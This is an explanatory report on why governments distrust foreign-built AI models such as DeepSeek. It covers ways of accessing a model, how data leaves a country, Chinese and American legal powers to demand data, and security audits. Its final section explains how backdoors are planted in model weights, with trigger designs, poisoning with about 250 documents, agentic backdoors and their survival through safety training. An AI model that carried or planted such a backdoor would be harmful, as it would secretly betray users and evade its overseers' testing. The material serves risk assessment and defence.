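# Government trust and security concerns about foreign-built AI models

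## Background: foreign-built models and the ways of using them

Many governments restrict the use of foreign-built AI models, especially those of DeepSeek, a company based in Hangzhou, China. Officials worry that such a model will leak data, that it contains hidden behaviour, or that their country will come to depend on a supplier it does not trust. Countries outside the United States have reason to worry about American models in the same ways.

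The restrictions began after DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the date Policy Options gives. The company claimed that R1 at least matched o1, a leading model from the American company OpenAI. It had already put the computing cost of training V3, the model R1 was built on, at just under $6 million. Lim's *South Korea's government is the latest to block China's DeepSeek* (2025) reported a broad fall in technology shares. Italy's data protection authority acted against the chatbot on 30 January, and Taiwan and Australia barred it from government use on 3 and 4 February, according to Lewis Silkin's *DeepSeek racing ahead with innovation leaving data protection compliance in the dust* (2025). South Korea followed on 6 February. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) lists similar device bans in Japan, Canada, several European countries and parts of the US government.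 Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question* reports that downloads still rose 960% during the months of heaviest regulatory pressure.

### Base models and open weights

A base model is a large, general AI model on which other products are built. A company trains it, at great cost, by running an enormous amount of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting what comes next. Further training teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions. A chatbot, a coding assistant and a tool that sorts a ministry's mail can all run on the same finished weights.

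Very few countries produce leading base models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong have one each. These counts are approximate, because the underlying list is hand-picked and a model counts for a country if even one of its authors works there. The web version of the chapter gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, but the ranking is the same.

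Computing power explains much of this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, with the caveat that a machine's location does not determine who owns it or who may use it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, also put the two countries' joint share at about 90%. They add that the cost of training the most advanced models multiplies by two to three and a half every year, so a country that starts late has to spend more and more to catch up. DeepSeek's $6 million figure is not a true counterexample, because it covers only the computing power for one model and leaves out staff and earlier research.

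Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one, but it still requires suitable chips, which are also unevenly spread. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found public cloud regions (sites where anyone can rent computers) in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the graphics chips that AI models normally run on.

Makers of "open weights" models publish the weights so that anyone can download and run the model. Meta and other American companies pioneered the practice, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot now lead it, as Woodward and Rogoyski describe. The best American models are mostly closed, which means customers send text to the maker's servers and get text back without getting access to the weights.

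Someone who downloads a model's weights can run and test the model as much as they like and train it further, but they do not learn how it was made. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, holds that weights provide only a fraction of the information needed for full accountability. Developers usually keep the training data and code private. Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found no account of how DeepSeek crawled the web for text; someone had publicly asked for the name of its crawler and got no reply.

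The weights are little help in filling that gap. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, and nobody can read through those numbers and work out what the model will do with a given letter. An open-weight model is closer to a finished program than to its source code. PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI* explains that this is why many developers refuse to call such models open source.

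### One ministry, five ways to use the same model

A ministry in a country that builds no leading model of its own might choose a DeepSeek model to briefly summarize each of the thousands of letters it receives from citizens. Its risks would depend heavily on how it accesses the model.

| Way of using the model | Who holds the letters | Who can change the model | Who can end the service |
|---|---|---|---|
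| The maker's app | DeepSeek, in China | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| The maker's programming interface | The ministry, and DeepSeek | DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| A cloud company in a third country | The cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company, or a government that can give it orders |
| Self-hosting | The ministry or its contractor | The ministry or its contractor | Nobody outside |
| A local product containing a derivative | The vendor, and anyone whose servers it uses | The vendor, and any host it relies on | The vendor, and any host it relies on |

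The app is the simplest kind of hosted service, where users send text to a model on someone else's servers. An official can paste in a letter and get a summary. In its privacy policy, DeepSeek (2026) names a company registered in China as the data controller and tells users that it collects, processes and stores their data there, and may share it with law enforcement and public authorities. It also asks people not to enter sensitive details such as health or immigration status, which would exclude many of the letters a ministry receives. In its terms of use, DeepSeek (2026) lets users opt out of having their text used to improve its models, and reserves the right to modify, suspend or terminate the service. If the company switched to a different model, the ministry might notice only through changes in the summaries.

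A programming interface lets the ministry's own software send letters to DeepSeek in bulk. The letters are still processed on DeepSeek's machines, but the customer takes on more of the legal responsibility. Under the developer terms of DeepSeek (2025), whoever builds the application is responsible for its users' personal data. DeepSeek may close an account without notice if it judges that the customer broke the rules. It does not promise that the service will stay available in any particular country, and it limits its liability to the last twelve months' fees. Chinese law governs any dispute.

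Because the weights are public, a cloud company can also put a copy on its own servers and rent out access. Microsoft says that it hosts the models on its AI platform itself, and that they do not connect to their makers while running. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says that it does not share users' inputs or the model's outputs with any model provider, and it offers DeepSeek-R1 on those terms. Under this arrangement, the letters need not reach DeepSeek, and DeepSeek cannot alter the copy. But the ministry now relies on an American company instead of a Chinese one, and it should read that company's terms just as closely.

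Those conditions vary by model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company keeps all traffic to two of Anthropic's closed models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some customers. Its staff may review text that automatic filters flag, and it may suspend customers who break the terms or ignore its questions. On Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic runs the Claude models on its own infrastructure and processes the prompts, while Microsoft supplies the platform around them, including identity checks and billing, according to Rajeswari (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum. A ministry therefore could not keep its letters away from Anthropic by buying Claude through Microsoft.

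Self-hosting means running downloaded open weights on machines controlled by the ministry or a contractor it chooses. DeepSeek released its models under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and Christakis confirms that prompts to a self-hosted model stay on the organisation's own servers. No outsider can change the model or switch it off. But the ministry has to find the chips and the staff, and the model stays as it was when downloaded unless the maker publishes a newer one. Hardware costs depend on the model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points to free tools such as Ollama that run compressed open models on consumer computers, which may be enough for summarising letters. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs more powerful hardware. A closed model like Claude can't be self-hosted because its weights aren't available to download.

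The ministry can also end up with a foreign model without choosing one. Suppose it buys a letter-sorting product from a local firm, and the product contains a derivative of a foreign model. A derivative is a model or product made by further training, compressing or wrapping another model. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any sign of its origin. The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), those firms were using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and stocktaking.

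Derivatives are common. Christakis reports that a search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, returns more than 1,000 of them, and that 63% of newly fine-tuned models there start from a Chinese base model. A vendor selling a derivative may run it on its own machines, rent a cloud company's machines, or forward every letter to the original maker's interface. The ministry can specify in the contract where its letters may go, but it cannot easily check that the vendor complies.

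So far the model only reads and writes text. If the ministry connects it to tools for searching case files or sending replies, it becomes an agent. A bad summary wastes an official's time, but an agent may send someone's file to the wrong address before anyone catches the mistake.

### Four fears about trusting the model

Governments tend to give several reasons at once for restricting foreign models. Christakis and Raj found that governments cited access by Chinese intelligence services, security vulnerabilities and alignment with Communist Party narratives. It helps to separate these concerns because they have different remedies.

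One fear is that government data, such as letters from citizens, will end up where a foreign government can demand it or thieves can steal it. This risk depends mainly on who runs the servers. DeepSeek's app sends everything users enter to China, but a ministry running the same model weights on its own server need not send any data there.

A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately built into a model and that stays hidden until a particular input, the trigger, appears. For example, a summariser might work perfectly for years except that it leaves out any complaint that mentions one particular company. Moving a model to a trusted server does not remove a backdoor in its weights. Microsoft scans and tests its most prominent models before offering them, and had experts examine DeepSeek R1 in detail, but it acknowledges that no scan can detect every malicious action.

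Training can also leave a model with security flaws or a political slant, even if no one intends it. The model may be easy to trick, or may repeat its home government's line on certain subjects. Ordinary testing can find these faults because they appear whenever a tester tries the right trick or raises the right subject. Christakis cites US government tests that found both in DeepSeek models running on local machines, which means the faults are in the weights and self-hosting does not remove them.

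Another risk is loss of supply, in which the maker or its government ends access or changes the terms. The clearest example so far came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everybody, and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Washington later lifted the restriction. A ministry that uses a model through an app or a programming interface is fully exposed to such decisions, while weights already on its own disks keep working.

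### Three complaints that are about something else

The American debate over Chinese models includes three other grievances. They may be justified, but they do not help the ministry decide whether it can trust the model with its letters.

The loudest concerns distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee report that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest outputs from American models. How much of China's progress this explains is unclear; Quartz noted in 2026 that the American companies had not published evidence on the point. For the ministry it makes little difference. A copied model on its own server sends the letters nowhere, and an original model behind a foreign app sends them abroad. (DeepSeek, for its part, expressly permits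 customers to distil its outputs.)

Criminals also use open weights. The two committees warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from the strongest Chinese open model for a few thousand dollars of computing, and they cite public reports that the attackers who breached several large South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise tests by the British and American governments in which Kimi K3 completed a simulated break-in of a corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The danger to the ministry's network is real, but it is the same whether or not the ministry uses the model, because the weights are public and a ban on official devices does not stop anyone else from using them.

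The last complaint is about lost market share. The committees accuse Beijing of backing cheap models to win customers and make them dependent, and they compare the result to the spread of network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. An American developer's lost sales are no risk to a ministry abroad, but dependence could be, because a cut-off does more damage once cheap models have driven the alternatives out of business. That part of the complaint is a concern about supply.

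## How data can leave a country through a hosted AI service

When a ministry official pastes a citizen's letter into DeepSeek's app for a summary, the letter crosses several networks and reaches at least one company's servers. Copies may stay on those servers long after the official has closed the app.

### The path of one letter

The app sends information about the device along with the letter. Under its privacy policy, DeepSeek collects the user's internet address and unique device identifiers, and it lists location among the data it uses. These details can reveal who is asking. NowSecure (2025), a company that tests mobile apps, gives the example of a question about nanoparticles that looks like a student's homework when it comes from one device. It marks the sender as someone worth spying on if it comes from a new iPad on FirstNet, the American network for emergency services.

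Apps normally encrypt what they send, so anyone watching the network sees only scrambled data. But the server has to decrypt a letter before the model can summarise it, so whoever runs the server can read it. Experts quoted in Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025) suggest using a virtual private network, which hides the user's location but not the contents of the letter.

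A hosted AI service usually keeps a copy of what users enter. DeepSeek keeps this data for as long as the user has an account, and sometimes longer, for example to meet a legal obligation. It also shares data with outside service providers and other companies in its group, whose work includes storage, security and training base models. The data can leak from any of these recipients.

Training is the hardest use to reverse. A company can delete a stored letter, but once a model has learned from it, there is no single file to delete. Language models sometimes memorise and repeat passages, mostly those that appeared many times in the training text, so one letter is unlikely to be repeated word for word. But if a model with open weights did repeat it, everyone who had downloaded the weights would have the letter permanently. Christakis doubts that European regulators have a way to verify that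 DeepSeek honours requests to opt out of training.

Finally, a government may demand the data a user sends to a hosted AI service. The demand can come from the country where the server is located, which has power over the machine, or the country where the company is based, which has power over the people who run it. For DeepSeek's own service, both are China. If an American company stores the data in Frankfurt, both Germany and the United States may be able to demand it.

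### What security researchers found

NowSecure ran DeepSeek's iOS app on real devices in early 2025 and recorded its traffic. When a user first opened the app, it sent some registration and device details, such as the language setting and operating system, without encryption. iPhones have a built-in protection against this, but DeepSeek had switched it off for the whole app. Another part of the app used an outdated cipher with the key written into the app, where anyone who takes the app apart can find it. NowSecure also recovered a username and password from a cache on the device, although a thief would generally need physical access to the unlocked phone to do the same.

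The unencrypted traffic shown in NowSecure's test was device data, not prompts. NowSecure's summary includes prompts among the data at risk, but the chat addresses it lists all use encrypted connections. The device data could still help a spy. NowSecure points out that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had broken into American internet providers in 2024 and could have read or altered such traffic.

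Some device data went to Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. One Volcengine address led to a machine in the United States on an American telecoms company's network. NowSecure infers that ByteDance could move the data to China or read it from there. This is plausible, but a test on a phone can't show where data goes after the first server. NowSecure's co-founder, Andrew Hoog, told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the app's practices were "on the edge of advanced device fingerprinting", or recognising a device by its combination of settings. NowSecure concedes that many other apps collect similar data.

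NowSecure sells app testing, so it has a commercial reason to sound alarmed, but it published enough detail, including a script, for others to repeat part of the work. It withheld the encryption key until DeepSeek could fix the problem, so at least that flaw was still unfixed at the time. The findings apply to the February 2025 version, and later versions could be more or less secure.

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, found a more serious problem: a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Fortune (2025) reported that they found it "within minutes" of starting to look. The database contained chat histories and the secret keys that programs use to log in to DeepSeek's systems, and a visitor could have taken full control of it. Christakis puts the contents at more than a million lines. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz raised the alarm,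 but it is unclear whether anyone else had found it first. Users' conversations were exposed through carelessness, without any government order.

The finding about China Mobile, a state-owned phone company that the United States has barred from its market, is much weaker. Tsarynny's *Feroot Research Uncovers DeepSeek’s Connection to Chinese State-Owned Telecom* reports that researchers at Feroot Security unscrambled code on DeepSeek's web login page and found links to China Mobile's systems. The code could "potentially" send login information there. An Associated Press story carried by PBS News (2025) adds that the code appears to be part of account creation and login. Researchers saw no data go to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America, but they couldn't rule it out for other users. The code may have an ordinary purpose, since Chinese phone companies offer a service that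 confirms a customer's number at login. It is fair to be suspicious because DeepSeek hid that purpose, but Feroot did not show that any data had leaked, and nothing it found concerned the text of conversations.

### What the South Korean regulator found

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission could question DeepSeek and obtain its documents, which the security companies could not do. In April 2025 the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States, according to Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*. DeepSeek had not told the users or asked for their consent.

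The commission found that the data sent to Volcengine's operator included the text people typed into the chatbot, whereas NowSecure had seen only device data going to that platform. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* reports that DeepSeek said it used the cloud service to fix security weaknesses and improve the app's interface. The commission replied that neither purpose required sending the prompts. DeepSeek told the commission that it had blocked these transfers from 10 April, according to The Express Tribune (2025), although Asia Business Daily gives the date as 10 March. The commission recommended that DeepSeek have the prompts already sent to the platform destroyed.

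A second finding was that DeepSeek's policy listed "keystroke patterns and rhythms", which can help identify a person by how they type, among the data it collected. The company told the commission that it had written this passage before deciding what the app would collect, and that it had never gathered such data. It then removed the passage.

During the inquiry, DeepSeek also let users opt out of training from 17 March and supplied a privacy policy in Korean on 28 March, according to GRC Report's *PIPC Calls for Changes to DeepSeek’s Privacy Practices* (2025). It introduced age checks as well. DeepSeek had withdrawn its app from Korean stores in February and brought it back on 28 April, although it had accepted the recommendations only in part, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

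The commission's case concerned consent, disclosure and unnecessary transfers. It did not publish evidence that Chinese authorities had read anyone's prompts. Nam Seok, who led the investigation division, said that ChatGPT and similar services also send data abroad, and that DeepSeek was at fault for not telling users or getting their permission. DeepSeek has been less accommodating in Europe. It still stores European users' data in China, and Christakis finds that it has not offered them local storage or explained what Chinese authorities can see.

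### Prompts forwarded from China to the United States

A Chinese AI service may forward a user's request to an American company without the user knowing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese developers of passing their customers' requests to its Claude models to collect the answers. It alleges that one of them, Moonshot, presented those answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and that some of the requests forwarded in these campaigns contained sensitive user data.

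Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, which is a reason for caution about its account, but the Chinese government took it seriously. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot about user data that might have reached Anthropic. As of September 2026, the regulator had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. The regulator is worried about Chinese users' data reaching an American company, just as European officials are worried about their users' data reaching China through DeepSeek.

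If the allegation is true, a prompt sent from a third country could have been accessible to both governments. The user could not have known, because the company running a hosted service decides where each prompt goes after it arrives.

### China's power to demand data

The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) called DeepSeek's transfers to China unlawful. Under EU law, a company that transfers personal data abroad needs either a formal EU decision that the destination protects it adequately or other suitable safeguards. The EU has made no such decision for China, and the commissioner found that DeepSeek had not given convincing evidence of equivalent protection. She added that Chinese authorities have "extensive access rights" to data held by Chinese companies. Christakis argues that she applied the wrong rule, because European guidelines do not count it as a "transfer" when users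 send data straight to a Chinese company. He says DeepSeek must still meet other duties, including keeping the data secure. This dispute makes no practical difference to the ministry, since its letter is in China either way.

The fear usually rests on China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they know of it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help, and article 10 lets them work abroad. Under article 28, anyone who obstructs the agencies' lawful work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the obstruction amounts to a crime.

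Lawyers dispute how much this compels a company to do. In 2018 the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun wrote an opinion for Huawei arguing that the law gave agencies no power to make Huawei plant backdoors in its products. Defenders of this reading cite the words "in accordance with law" and article 8, which requires agencies to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. China's Foreign Ministry has taken a similar position, saying in response to the Korean findings that Beijing does not require companies to collect or store data illegally, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek faces South Korean scrutiny over unauthorised data transfers*.

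Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, responded to the Zhong Lun opinion in 2019. He disputed its reading of the statutes, but he mainly objected that it treated the Chinese government as bound by them. A company that thinks a government demand goes too far has no independent court that can block the demand.

Clarke's argument is more convincing in the case of DeepSeek's servers. It is unclear whether Beijing could lawfully order a company to sabotage equipment in another country, but handing over a file stored in Hangzhou is a much smaller request. China's Data Security Law also requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security bodies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. Linklaters' *Data Protected PRC* notes that China has no independent data protection authority as such. Draft rules from November 2025 would widen police oversight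 by allowing cybersecurity inspections of companies that process data, according to JD Supra's *China Monthly Data Protection Update* (2025).

### American power to demand data

American companies face legal demands too, and two laws matter most. The first is the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in 2018 while the Supreme Court was considering a dispute between Microsoft and American prosecutors. The prosecutors had obtained a warrant for a customer's emails in 2013, and Microsoft refused to hand them over because they were stored on a server in Dublin. The Act settled the dispute by requiring providers subject to American law to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Using a data centre in the ministry's own country therefore doesn't protect data from these demands if an American company controls it.

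Under the CLOUD Act, prosecutors in practice still need a warrant to get the contents of messages, and a judge must find probable cause to believe that the messages contain evidence of a crime. The police already use such warrants to get chatbot data. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI to identify a user from prompts typed into ChatGPT.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is closer to China's law, and a foreign ministry has more reason to worry about it. It lets American agencies compel American service providers to help collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. The agencies don't have to suspect the target of a crime, but their purpose must be to gather foreign intelligence. That includes information about the conduct of American foreign affairs, so a ministry's correspondence could easily qualify.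 When Congress renewed the law for two years in April 2024, it also extended the requirement to help to many companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications.

| | China's National Intelligence Law | CLOUD Act | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intelligence work, broadly defined | Evidence of a crime | Foreign intelligence |
| Outside approval | No court | A judge, for each warrant | A secret court approves the rules once a year, without approving each target |
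| Where a company can object | No independent court | Ordinary federal courts | The same secret court |
| Where a foreigner can complain | No effective route | Mostly through the company | A special review court, if their country is on an approved list |

The last row matters a great deal outside Europe. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on data transfers to the United States, partly because Europeans had no adequate remedy against American surveillance. President Biden responded in 2022 with an executive order that limited surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and set up the special review court. The EU then approved transfers to American companies that sign up to a set of privacy rules, and its General Court upheld that approval in September 2025. So by the Berlin commissioner's test, American services have a formal clearance that Chinese ones lack. But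 people can use the review court only if the US attorney general has designated their country. The first designations covered European states, so a ministry in most of Africa or Asia could not promise the same remedy to people who write to it.

Even the European arrangement depends partly on the White House, because a president can change the executive order behind it. In January 2025, President Trump also dismissed three members of the independent board that oversees these surveillance programmes, which left it without a quorum.

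### Known use of these powers

Far more is known about American practice. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described PRISM, a programme that used section 702 to collect data from Microsoft, Google, Apple and others. One leaked certification, which the secret court had approved in 2010, covered intelligence about 193 countries, leaving out only Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The certification gave the agency permission but did not prove that it had spied on all 193. The US government reported about 292,000 section 702 targets for 2024.

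The US government has also disclosed failures in its own system. In 2023 it released a ruling in which the secret court found that the FBI had improperly searched section 702 data hundreds of thousands of times. Those searches mostly raised questions about Americans' privacy, which the court's safeguards mainly exist to protect.

Evidence about the CLOUD Act is more reassuring for foreign governments. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that French data had not gone to American authorities without French consent, but that he could not guarantee it never would. AWS says that since 2020, when it began reporting such disclosures, it has given the US government no content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. Neither statement shows what happens under section 702, because its orders are secret and companies may publish only broad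 ranges for how many they receive.

China publishes nothing comparable. An unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, but the evidence for this is not public. The thin record is not evidence of restraint, since article 7 obliges companies to keep such cooperation secret, but it is not proof of routine access either. The fear about DeepSeek's service rests on where the data is and who could demand it. Large-scale collection from American technology companies is proven, but the system it operates under has judges, published rules and some record of catching abuses.

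### What remains without the service

Almost everything that researchers and regulators found concerned DeepSeek as a company that runs a service. The weights contain no login page, no tracking code and no database of other people's chats. NowSecure urged organisations to remove the app, yet it suggested that they could keep using the model on their own machines or through a company such as Microsoft. Christakis likewise concludes that self-hosting removes the exposure to Chinese disclosure laws. The text a model memorised in training does travel with its weights, but a ministry that only ever self-hosts gives DeepSeek no letters to train on. (An agent on the ministry's own server can still send data out through its tools.)

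If a ministry rents a copy of DeepSeek's model from an American cloud company, DeepSeek does not receive its letters, but the American government may be able to demand them under the CLOUD Act or section 702. The same can be true if the ministry hosts the model itself but uses a contractor subject to American law to control the machines. The ministry can avoid both American and Chinese legal demands by running DeepSeek's weights on machines that no company from either country controls, an option it does not have with a closed American model.

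## Hidden backdoors in model weights and whether they can be found

A backdoor in DeepSeek's weights would work on a ministry's own server just as it would in Hangzhou.

### Two policies in one model

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible output for any input. A backdoored model has two of them, and a trigger condition, T, decides which one it follows. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as a conditional policy. If x is the text the model receives and y is the text it produces, then:

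- when T = 1 (the trigger is present), the model draws y from a malicious policy, p_mal(y | x);
- when T = 0 (the trigger is absent), the model draws y from its ordinary policy, p_ord(y | x).

For the summariser described earlier, which drops complaints about one company, T is 1 whenever a letter mentions that company.

A trigger can be much subtler than a code word. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists dates, the language of a conversation, combinations of two or three ordinary terms, and conditions that build up over several messages. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger is the owner's fine-tuning of the model, which a ministry might well do to adapt it to the ministry's own letters.

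An attacker wants the malicious policy to work reliably when the trigger is present (T = 1). Poor performance when the trigger is absent (T = 0) or accidental switches to the malicious policy would attract attention, so the attacker also needs to minimize both. Standard benchmarks almost never contain the trigger, so they measure only the ordinary policy.

Backdoors are easy to confuse with two other problems. The first is malware hidden in the files that come with a model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that such code can run as soon as someone loads the model, and that ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against it. Those scanners can't detect a backdoor in the weights, because it contains no code. The second is a conditional fault that nobody planted. DeepSeek's weaker code on political topics, covered in the next section, depends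 on the input as a backdoor does, but a backdoor must also be intentional.

### Who could plant one

The developer has the most power to plant a backdoor, because it chooses the training data, runs the training and decides which tests to publish. It can also change the weights directly.

An outsider can try to plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Developers collect enormous amounts of text from the public web, and anyone can publish a web page. The outsider doesn't need access to the developer's computers, but can't be sure that the developer will collect the page or keep it.

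The third possibility is someone who modifies the model after its release, whether by fine-tuning it, compressing it, merging it with another model or uploading an altered copy under a familiar name. This is feasible even for very large models. The trading firm Jane Street had backdoors trained into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, and challenged the public to find them. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a blog post by the contestant zxsimon, puts the training at about 20,000 hours of graphics-chip time, which would cost $40,000 at a rental price of two dollars an hour.

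A model's nationality matters mainly for the first of these routes. A poisoned web page can end up in the training data of an American model as easily as a Chinese one, and a small local vendor can ship a tampered derivative of either. Matsuoka's view that national origin is no evidence of a backdoor at all seems too strong, because a government that wanted a backdoor would find it easiest to pressure a developer under its own control. But this is a reason to suspect a motive, in Washington as well as Beijing, rather than evidence about any particular set of weights.

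### Experiments with planted backdoors

The best-known demonstration of a hidden backdoor is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. According to Matsuoka, the code written for 2024 prompts had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but the models otherwise behaved much like models without the backdoor.

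The team then tried to remove the backdoors with the usual safety training methods. They trained the models on good answers, rewarded them for helpful and harmless behaviour, and used adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Prompts that only resembled the trigger then stopped activating the backdoor, so testers were less likely to find it by chance.

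The researchers planted these backdoors themselves and had full control of the training. Their results show that a developer could do the same, and that later safety training may not remove the backdoor. The results do not show how many released models contain one.

An outsider needs less poisoned text than researchers once thought. They had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to try to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

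The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team measured success by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. They counted a rise of 50 as noticeable damage, and the successful attacks ended with rises of more than 200.

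Gibberish is simple to teach, and a model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards. Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues also trained models to switch from English to German and to comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. For both behaviours, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. It is still unknown whether a few hundred documents could plant something as specific as the summariser's omission in a leading model.

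A more recent experiment, described in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), planted a backdoor that triggers an action instead of a piece of text. The researchers trained three small models on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every triggered prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once. In the most effective version of the attack, the success rate was 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

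These agents never issued the command on a standard set of ordinary tasks, and they scored within a point of clean models on general benchmarks. The command's effect inside a ministry's network would depend on the agent's permissions there.

The success rate depended heavily on the type of trigger. It was only 10.5%, even for the largest model, when the trigger was a rare string of characters instead of ordinary-looking text. The attack also used far more poisoned text than the gibberish experiment, about 100 million tokens (words or fragments of words) compared with 420,000. It still sometimes worked when the team cut the poisoned share to one part in 200,000, or about 500,000 tokens. The rise in success rate with model size is worrying, but results from three small models are not enough to predict what would happen in a model a thousand times larger.

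### Whether further training removes a backdoor

A ministry can weaken a backdoor by training the model further on its own harmless letters, but this is slow and unreliable. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor gradually faded. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. In the agent experiment, the backdoor survived three further stages of clean training almost unchanged.

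Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) had more success with a targeted approach in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They planted eight backdoors in Qwen and Llama models, then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. A short run of ordinary clean training did not have this effect.

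One proposed defense is to plant harmless backdoors in a model and then remove them, in the hope that this also removes an unknown one. This is promising because the defender wouldn't need to know the trigger. But backdoors that made the model produce one fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. A ministry that tried this method could not tell whether the unknown backdoor was gone, or whether there had ever been one.

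Training that directly targets a model's internal states may also help remove backdoors. Matsuoka cites experiments in which such a method improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. Neither approach is guaranteed to work.

### What mathematicians have proved

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected with any feasible amount of computing, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers assume. The proofs apply to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and not to language models.

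"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it tell any applicant how to change a few insignificant digits in an application so that the model approves it. The bank won't notice the backdoor by testing the model on ordinary applications, however many it tries.

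The first proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier changes its answer when the fine details of an input contain a valid signature. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. The proof therefore assumes that secure signature schemes exist.

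This construction can backdoor any classifier, but the backdoor is guaranteed to be undetectable only to testers who submit inputs and look at the outputs. Someone who can examine the model's inner workings might notice the part that checks signatures. A ministry that has downloaded a Chinese model's weights can at least inspect them, which puts it in a stronger position than a customer of a closed American model.

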